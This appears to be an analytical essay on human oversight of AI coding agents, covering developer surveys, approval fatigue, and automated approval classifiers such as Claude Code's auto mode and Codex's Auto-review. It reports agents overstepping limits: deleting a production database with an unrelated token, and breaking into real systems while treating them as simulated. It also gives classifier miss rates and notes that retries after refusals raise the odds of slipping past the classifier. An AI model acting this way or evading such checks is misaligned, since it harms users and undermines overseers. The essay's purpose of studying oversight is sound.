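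Companies could learn more from records they already hold. Anthropic, for example, can follow sessions and accounts in Claude Code, so it could count interruptions, refused actions and corrections in a person's first sessions on a codebase and compare them with later sessions of similar complexity on the same codebase. This would measure how new the code is to the supervisor, provided that the person had not worked on it before without Claude. It would miss a developer who spends an hour reading the refund code in another window, because the agent's log would record only an hour without activity.

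## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

People can describe checks that are missing from an agent's log, such as an hour spent reading the refund code in another window, and can explain why they skipped other checks. In recent interviews and surveys, most practitioners say surprising requests and high stakes make them look more carefully. Some also say they trust the agent when they know too little to judge its work. Both can be true, depending on who the task is new to.

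### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to take part, which is partly why 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, which helps explain why the answers fell into those stages.

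All the developers wanted to set limits beforehand, but some put far more work into it than others. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly updated an instruction file that explained the codebase to the agent, and a third had hardly touched the default settings. The main difficulty was that developers felt they had little control once the agent started. One said it sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. The model can ignore an instruction file, so a limit that the surrounding software enforces is safer. But some developers could not choose their own settings, because another team had set up the agent.

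To stop the agent from making important decisions alone, developers drafted plans with it, split jobs into parts that they could test separately, or wrote the central lines of code themselves. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" that an agent would settle a technical question one way in one part of a project and, hours later, another way in a different part.

Developers found it hard to know how much detail to give the agent. One gave the example of asking for code to plan a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes code for exactly that route, but the developer wants code that lets the user choose how long to stop. Explaining every such assumption can take longer than writing the code.

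Most of the developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because developers gave agents small tasks. Tasks on production code (code for live systems) typically took a minute or less. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One had found that a confused agent did not recover when redirected, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If restarting is the usual remedy, watching a one-minute task saves less than a minute, though watching matters more when the agent is about to do something irreversible.

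The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because they had not written the code themselves. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each correction also meant more reading, since the agent might have changed something else while making it. For a 400-line change that needs three corrections, rereading it all each time could mean reading 1,600 lines.

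### Four shortcuts in reviewing

Few people can read that much for every task, so the developers used shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four, all from after-the-fact review, because the developers discussed that stage most.

One shortcut developers took was to read the agent's plan and assume that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. This fails if the agent departs from the plan, or if the mistake is in a detail the plan leaves out, as it was in the online shop's refund job.

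Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would then review the tests instead, which are usually shorter. But the tests would have to be very good, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

A third shortcut was skimming. One developer looked over the name and inputs of each function and asked the agent about any that seemed out of place. They also compared the changes with the agent's explanation, to check that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can reveal changes that don't match the explanation, but not a bad idea that the agent described accurately.

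Finally, developers trusted the agent when they used libraries or languages they didn't know well. One said of code that used a library they had never worked with, "I usually will have to trust the model." The developer who shipped a feature in Go, a language they barely knew, relied on the agent in much the same way.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in 4 of 68 cases, or about 6%. If they always make the same mistakes, their shared answer is wrong 20% of the time, the same as one agent's answer. A developer who doesn't know the subject will find it hard to tell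 how often the agents make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues disagreed at first about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and concluded that they were imperfect but necessary. That seems fair for plans, tests and skimming, which all give the developer something to check. Trusting the agent because the subject is unfamiliar is harder to defend, since it can leave the work without a real check.

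### What people say about permission requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey that 115 people completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers found respondents through their own contacts, social media and Reddit, so the percentages describe volunteers rather than developers in general.

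Of these 107 people, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. When the work was important or risky, 70.1% said they watched the agent more closely.

Fewer admitted to stepping back after an agent had performed reliably (31.8%) or to becoming less careful about permission requests over time (33.6%). One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver something, said they would read none of the code and would ship it if it worked when they tried it.

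Of 107 respondents, about 68 said they look harder at surprises and 36 said they have grown less careful. The published totals don't show how many said both, which could be anywhere from none to all 36. If all 36 did, they may be saving their attention for odd requests, which would be a reasonable response to having too many prompts.

The two studies also seem to conflict on live monitoring. It was rare in the 2025 interviews, but 69.2% of the 2026 respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Agents' tasks may have grown longer between the two studies. The questions also differed, and someone who interrupts only occasionally could truthfully choose the 2026 answer. In Anthropic's records, even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of turns.

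The table gives some of the conditions that affected whether respondents would grant a request.

| What the agent asks for | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow it | 98.1% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to allow it | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow it | 69.2% |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow it | 67.3% |
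| Sensitive data | Would never allow it | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never allow it | 58.9% |
| Root or sudo access (full control of the computer) | Would never allow it | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never allow it | 23.4% |

Only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely, perhaps because developers can often undo a deletion, unlike a password leak. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of code.

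Some of these preferences can conflict. A person may approve an agent's request for access to a project folder because it is read-only, but the folder may contain customer records or passwords that the person said they would never share.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do things its user did not want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected their refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

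### When careful people defer to the agent

A request can surprise people only if they had some idea of what to expect. This largely explains how people can become more careful when something surprises them and still defer to the agent on unfamiliar work.

When a task is new to the agent but familiar to its supervisor, the supervisor's surprise is a useful warning. For example, an engineer who knows an insurer's pension system is likely to catch mistakes by checking unexpected requests more closely.

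A supervisor who is new to a task may not be able to tell a wrong step from a right one. The developer who had never used the library did not know enough about it to notice if the agent used it in an unusual way. A person can also check the agent's work carefully and still defer to it. The Go developer read every line and then accepted code they could not judge.

When a task is new only to the organisation, the supervisor may know the subject well and still relax supervision too early because the agent feels familiar. In the survey, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. That trust may come from other work. The prompts may also look familiar. At the online shop, a request to run a script could look nearly the same during the test-file chore and the refund job, so a developer who stopped reading such requests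 during the chore may not resume for the refunds.

The timing of the decision also matters. Refusing a permission request is easy, because the person doesn't need to understand the command and the agent can often find another way. Rejecting finished work is harder. The Go developer would have had to give up the feature, find a colleague who knew Go, or write it in a language that was new to them. This may help explain why the caution in these studies appears mostly in answers about permissions, and the deference in accounts of reviewing finished code.

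This explanation fits the reports, but neither study tested it by asking the same people to compare a familiar task with an unfamiliar one. The 63.6% figure is about unexpected requests, which can come up on any task. The closest evidence on unfamiliar requests comes from a few interviewees in the study by Salerno and colleagues. One read requests more carefully when something was unfamiliar, and others were wary of commands they did not know.

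### How trust grew among Anthropic's engineers

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. The most capable models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the results describe how people delegated to earlier models.

The engineers tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring, or unlikely to do much harm if done badly. They mostly kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation for themselves. But many delegated simple work in areas they knew little about. One engineer said that Claude made up for their limited knowledge of Git and Linux.

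One engineer compared learning to trust Claude to learning to trust Google Maps. They first used Maps only for routes they didn't know, then for routes they mostly knew, and eventually for their daily commute. Similarly, they started by asking Claude for database queries in a language they didn't know, but not for Python, which they did know.

This engineer reversed the common policy by starting with unfamiliar work. That makes sense for getting help, which is most useful where a person's own skills are weakest. But it is a poor way to build a track record, because the engineer was least able to check the early successes. For example, a query can run without an error and still return the wrong customers.

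Other engineers preferred to use Claude on subjects they knew so that they could verify the results. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest, with a problem that only an experienced person would have recognised.

More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work, a range that includes people who could delegate nothing. Respondents may also have differed on whether "fully" allowed for light checking. The engineers said they worked actively with Claude and validated its output, especially when the stakes were high.

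Their logs show they also stepped in less often. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of tool calls without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Tasks became more complex over the same period. These figures don't confirm the engineers' accounts, but they are compatible with them, since the engineers may have been giving better instructions or checking more at the end.

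Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Some of this was outside their expertise, such as user interfaces built by engineers who normally work on servers. Some engineers feared losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A few solved problems without it to stay in practice.

These answers probably make both Claude and its supervisors look somewhat better than they were. The respondents worked for the company that makes Claude and did not answer anonymously. The interviewees were also the first 53 people to respond and may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

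### What people can't report about themselves

Interviews and surveys can't measure d, the chance that a review catches a failure, because people can't report mistakes they didn't notice. A developer who caught six of an agent's errors and missed four will remember the six, and may conclude that their reviews work well.

People also misjudge things they experienced directly. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Salerno and colleagues think more than 33.6% of their respondents have probably become less careful, because people may not notice the change in themselves. They also cite eye-tracking research in which code reviewers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions.

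Survey answers can depend as much on the wording of a question as on the respondent's behaviour. 70.1% of the respondents said that they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully. In the full sample of 115, 73.0% said that they fully understood what their agents did and 62.6% expressed doubts about whether agents did what they claimed, so at least 41 people gave both answers. They may have meant that they understood the agent's output rather than the agent itself. In the interviews, where the researchers could ask follow-up questions, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

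Self-reports are more useful for learning why people act as they do. A log can show that someone approved a request in two seconds, but not that they had a deadline or had seen twenty similar requests that day. Respondents may exaggerate how carefully they work, because carefulness sounds professional, but they have little reason to falsely say they accepted code they couldn't judge. The accounts of deference are therefore probably true, although only a few people gave them.

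### A sudden change in company policy?

Surveys of managers seem to show companies becoming more cautious in the summer of 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked people whether their organisations let agents make changes to production on automated checks alone. Among respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents, 75% said in July that their organisations allowed this or planned to within a year, compared with 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

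The August sample was 140 self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. About 22 of them worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is roughly 66 of the remaining 118. July's respondents were a separate group of 108 enterprises, according to the business briefing Renascence. If both samples had been random, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 12 percentage points, so a 19-point fall would probably have been real.

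The July and August samples were not random, and the mix of respondents changed. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August sample. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so having more of them in August does not explain the drop. The two samples could still have differed in other ways, such as industry or company size.

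Another result suggests that they did. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment said that at least one agent or feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers within the previous 12 months. Renascence gives 49% for a similar question in July. If both questions covered 12 months, the two periods overlapped by eleven months, and one new month is unlikely to have added 12 points. Part of the gap may be because the August figure excludes organisations that don't test.

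The June survey makes a steady trend look even less likely. About two-thirds of respondents already allowed such changes or were working towards them, according to Machine Learning Times, which reprinted the results. The share would then have risen in July and dropped sharply in August, which is fast for a shift in company policy.

The August figure also combines current practice with plans. Of the organisations with autonomous agents, 32% already let some changes through without review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards this, and could drop their plans more easily than the first group could rebuild a working system. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

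The results suggest that about a third of these organisations had stopped reviewing some low-risk changes by August, while many others intended to keep a person involved. A larger survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is consistent with this. It covered 1,100 developers and technology professionals and found that most organisations still limited their agents' autonomy, according to *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026). VentureBeat asked specifically about low-risk changes, so the answers don't show whether companies treat new tasks differently from established ones.

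### How far developers stand for other professions

Most of the detailed evidence comes from software, and surveys of other fields tend to be less specific. Fortune (2025) describes a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business. This preference for routine work is close to the common policy, but the leaders were describing what they would allow, which may differ from what their staff do. The survey's sponsors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, also sell automation and cloud services. Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, but it asked about AI in general.

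Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to have more trouble than the experienced developers they interviewed. They are probably right where the difficulty is technical, because developers can run tests, compare versions line by line, confine an agent to a sandbox and restore deleted files. Many had also reviewed colleagues' code long before they used agents. Much office work has no tests to trust, so people have to rely on the plan, a quick skim or the agent itself.

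Other professionals who know their subject well may have an advantage over a developer reviewing an agent's code in an unfamiliar language. An accountant, for example, is trained to review a ledger, even if they have no idea how the agent produced it.

The online shop's customer-service manager might be in a similar position with an agent that answers emails about refunds. The manager knows the refund policy well enough to spot a wrong promise immediately. But if the agent sends its replies automatically, the customer will read the promise first, and the shop may have to honour it. Saving the replies as drafts would let the manager correct them before they are sent.

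## Accidents and the approval systems built to prevent them

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company had no step for reviewing the agent's changes before they reached live data. To prevent accidents like this without asking a person about every step, AI companies have built systems in which a second model approves or refuses an agent's actions. The decision depends mainly on how much damage the action could do and what the user authorised, and hardly at all on whether the task is new.

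### The deleted database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When some login details did not match, the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it used an access token from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was stored on that volume, along with the backups.

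Live monitoring made no difference. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane was watching at the time and realised something was wrong when messages arrived about systems going down. The next day, a Saturday, the rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

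Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, where deletion took effect at once and the customer could not undo it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

The two accounts differ on whether the token could have been restricted. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, did not know it could also delete data, and complains that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process made the broadest one the easiest to create. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a token works, not what it can do. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

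The safety rules PocketOS had put in the project's settings did not help because the model could break them, just as it could break rules in an instruction file. Crane concludes that the systems a model connects to must enforce the limits.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but the explanation is weak evidence because the model wrote it afterward, in reply to an angry customer. When Anthropic questioned its models about later incidents, their answers changed with the wording of the question.

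### Vague requests and a test that was not a simulation

Anthropic's internal log of its agents' mistakes includes less dramatic cases. In two of them, a user made an ordinary request and the agent filled in a missing detail itself. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

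The most serious cases happened during tests of models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the models connected. Anthropic later identified four incidents, across seven runs, in which models broke into real systems. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and none of the instructions listed which systems were part of the exercise.

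The models responded differently to evidence that the systems they were acting on were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model got into other people's accounts and stopped when it concluded they were real, but in most replays it continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated.

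Anthropic first treated these incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now judges that the models read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. The models were running without the usual safeguards and had instructions to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do anything similar. An accidental internet connection isn't necessary for this kind of behaviour, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took actions that nobody had authorised.

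### Tasks that become unfamiliar halfway

The PocketOS task could fairly be called routine when it started. That changed when the login details failed and the agent turned to a different system, using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. Any record the agent had on routine tasks no longer applied, because the setting had changed during the run. A supervisor who had correctly labeled the task routine at the start would have had the wrong label from then on.

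A similar incident inside Anthropic did no damage. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was uploading a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent moved from this routine office task to a different one, trying to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

Failures of this kind may account for a large part of the risk in established work. Suppose 2% of the online shop's 900 established tasks each month, or 18, run into an obstacle that changes the job. Suppose also that the agent fails on 20% of these, as it does on unfamiliar work. Those 18 tasks would produce 3.6 of the nine failures the shop expects. If a review costs $10 and catches 60% of failures, reviewing all 900 tasks would cost $9,000 and save $2,700. Reviewing only the 18 would cost $180 and save about $1,080.

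The shop would need a way to find the 18. Useful signs include a login or token the agent has not used before on this job, a system the user did not mention, and an attempt to repair something outside the original request. Software can detect many of these without using the agent's record. It would probably also flag some harmless detours, which would reduce the saving.

Relying on the agent to notice the change looks unwise. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Its earlier steps seem to have shaped how it interpreted later ones.

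In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the incident and inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when the reminder was three turns old, and in none without a reminder. The replays cover only one extreme case, and some of the responses from the surrounding systems were invented. The results still favour checking each action when the agent proposes it, and having something other than the agent doing the task make that check.

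### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can show that a failure is possible and often how it happened, but not how common it is. Crane's account does not include the number of agents that met the same mismatch that month and asked for new login details. Without a count of uneventful runs, one deletion is compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred or one in ten million.

Unusually, Anthropic reported how many transcripts it searched for the cybersecurity incidents, but this does not settle how often such incidents occur. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident elsewhere, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million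 is about one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mainly because most transcripts in the larger search came from work that gave the model no comparable opportunity.

Published accidents are also a biased sample of what goes wrong. A deleted database is immediately obvious, and its owner has good reason to complain in public. If an agent paid slightly wrong refunds for six months, the problem would be harder to notice and less interesting to post about. Safeguards that companies design in response to accidents are therefore likely to protect against deletions and leaks better than against incorrect work.

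### How auto mode works

Claude Code's standard protection against such accidents used to be the approval prompt. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its more recent figure is 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

High approval rates alone don't prove that people have stopped reading requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them if 99 of every 100 were harmless. The lower approval rate for plans may be a sign that people read plans more carefully, but plans also give people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Showing that people miss dangerous requests requires an experiment in which the researchers know which requests are dangerous.

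Many users had already turned off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would often have run with no check at all.

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, replaces most prompts with decisions by software. As Anthropic describes the original design, an action goes through up to three steps:

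1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run immediately. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because people can inspect and undo them with a tool such as Git.
3. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the action.

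The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, in which a model gives a one-word answer and is told to block the action when in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the filter and skip this slower check.

During the shop's morning chore, the forty edits would pass at the second step, and only the command that runs the tests would reach the classifier. In the afternoon, the command to run the refund code against the live payment service would also reach it. The classifier would handle both commands the same way, although one belongs to an established task and the other to a new one.

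The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier, and removes tool results mainly because outside text might contain misleading instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. When it received only the agent's actions, the classifier caught the most, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

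The Mythos 5 incident supports hiding the explanations, because monitors that read the model's reasoning missed it in Anthropic's tests. The reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But with the tool results hidden, if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't distinguish a number found in a search from one the agent made up.

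When an action is refused, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The original version ended an unattended run at that point, since nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic, the current version blocks the refused action but lets the agent keep working.

### What the published results show

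Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40. It also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which more than doubles the miss rate. Anthropic chose to include the second stage, accepting more risk in return for far fewer interruptions.

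The 17% is imprecise because it corresponds to nine misses out of 52. A standard way to express the uncertainty is to keep every true miss rate m for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.173 − m| ≤ 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/52).

Solving this gives a range of about 9% to 30% for the share of overreaching actions the classifier might miss. The range for wrongly blocked actions is much narrower, at 0.3% to 0.5%, because it is based on 10,000 cases.

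The range accounts only for chance, not for how the 52 cases were selected. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreaching that nobody noticed. A different set of cases can give a very different result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions.

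The number of harmful actions users should expect also depends on how often agents overreach, which neither percentage measures. Suppose they overreach in one action out of 10,000. In a million actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 overreaching ones, miss 17, and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. That is tolerable when the agent only has to retry once after a mistake. But if a person had to review every refusal, they would soon learn that the right answer was nearly always yes, and approval fatigue could return.

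Refusals are therefore poor evidence that the system is preventing accidents. The software company Gusto saw at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier does "real work". If a session contained 26 ordinary actions and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, false alarms alone would produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions.

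An agent that keeps trying after refusals has more chances to get an overreaching action past the classifier. If the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each attempt independently, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Bringing in a person after three refusals limits the number of attempts. Unattended runs no longer have this protection, and nobody is likely to notice a miss in them quickly.

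### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent did a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request concerned the same pull request but did not mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the next one.

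Examining the consequences of a force-push more closely does not show whether the user wants it, because the consequences are the same either way. The answer depends on what the user meant, and sometimes the user had not considered a force-push at all. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

According to Anthropic, the current rules require a user who wants to lift a block to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. The permission normally covers one action. If a user types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a prohibition, but such restrictions are less reliable over long sessions because the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and the message can disappear when the software condenses older text. Anthropic recommends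 a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

Consent is probably hardest to judge on tasks that are new to the user. A developer who knows the payment system can say in advance that the agent may reset the test database but not the live one. A developer who inherited the system last week may not know that the two are connected, and will give a vaguer instruction. The classifier then has less evidence of what the user has allowed, and the agent is also more likely to make a mistake.

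Auto mode makes this somewhat worse by encouraging the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, as Anthropic acknowledges. The agent still asks when the user's instructions call for it. Asking is often the easiest way to find out what a vague instruction meant, and the classifier cannot replace it because it can only allow or refuse an action the agent has already chosen. Anyone giving an agent unfamiliar work should probably tell it to ask when instructions are unclear.

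### Auto mode compared with people

By August 2026, Anthropic was confident enough to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, and it has since made it the default for interactive sessions on all plans. Part of the evidence for the change came from real sessions in May and June that an automatic safety system had flagged. A model graded these sessions for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

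This comparison favours auto mode, but it has two weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was risky. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so either mode could have the higher overall rate of serious harm. For example, if the system flagged 1% of auto mode sessions and 0.3% of manual ones, then out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, 24 auto mode sessions and 19 manual ones would have involved serious harm.

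Whether auto mode is an improvement also depends on how the user handled approvals before. A classifier that catches most overreaching actions is clearly better for someone who had turned off all the checks. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads and understands every request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

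### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, but it handles only requests to act outside a sandbox. The sandbox limits which files Codex can change and blocks network access by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that these limits stay in place, and that the reviewer, a separate agent, replaces the person only when Codex asks to go beyond them.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

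| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Read-only tools and edits inside the project | Everything inside the sandbox |
| What the second model reviews | Most commands, web requests and outside changes | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| Refusals in ordinary work | 0.4% of actions | 0.9% of reviewed requests |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

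The bottom row does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues generated their test cases artificially because real traffic contained too few dangerous actions, and artificial cases may be easier to recognise. Anthropic's classifier also did better on artificial cases than on real ones, missing 5.7% of 1,000 generated data leaks. A fair comparison would require running both reviewers on the same real cases.

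The difference in design matters more, because a sandbox prevents whole classes of accident without anyone having to judge intentions. If PocketOS's agent had worked in one without network access, it could not have contacted Railway unless a reviewer or a person let it. But the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent may be able to delete a week of unsaved work from the project folder without asking. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that a harmful request can look harmless.

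### The same command with different effects

Both reviewers have to predict an action's effects, mostly from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why that can fail. Its example is a common command that clears out generated files and rebuilds a program. In one project, the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another with different build instructions, it deletes the source code and its history. A developer who has approved this command many times would see nothing unusual in the second project.

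Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that tests an agent's command before approving it. Caper saves the state of a container (a closed environment), runs the command there, and writes a short report of what changed. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

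They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool did something destructive that its name did not reveal. Each was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Without the report, the reviewing model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When the model had to predict the command's effects instead of observing them, it prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

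The method works as long as the effects stay inside the container. Restoring a saved state can't undo a sent email or a payment, so Wu and colleagues turned off network access. At PocketOS, Caper would have reported that the agent was trying to contact another system, but not that the request would delete a production database there. A trial run also shows only what a command does that time, and the same command may do something different later.

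### Sorting by reversibility or by familiarity

The accidents are a good reason to sort actions by reversibility (whether someone can undo them) and reach (how many people and systems they affect). Software can apply such a rule to each action as it comes up, without relying on a label from the start of the task or on a track record. Auto mode's current rules, for example, would cover the PocketOS deletion because they block the agent from destroying stored data that it did not create and the user did not name.

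Few actions would need a person's approval. In Anthropic's earlier sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Someone who approved only those would see about one action in 125 and have more time to read each request. The rule also has to account for how many people an action affects, since an action that someone can undo may still stop hundreds of other people's work in the meantime.

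Reversibility has another advantage over familiarity: a company can build it in faster than anyone can make an agent experienced at a new task. By adding a delay, Railway made a previously irreversible deletion reversible for every customer and every agent at once.

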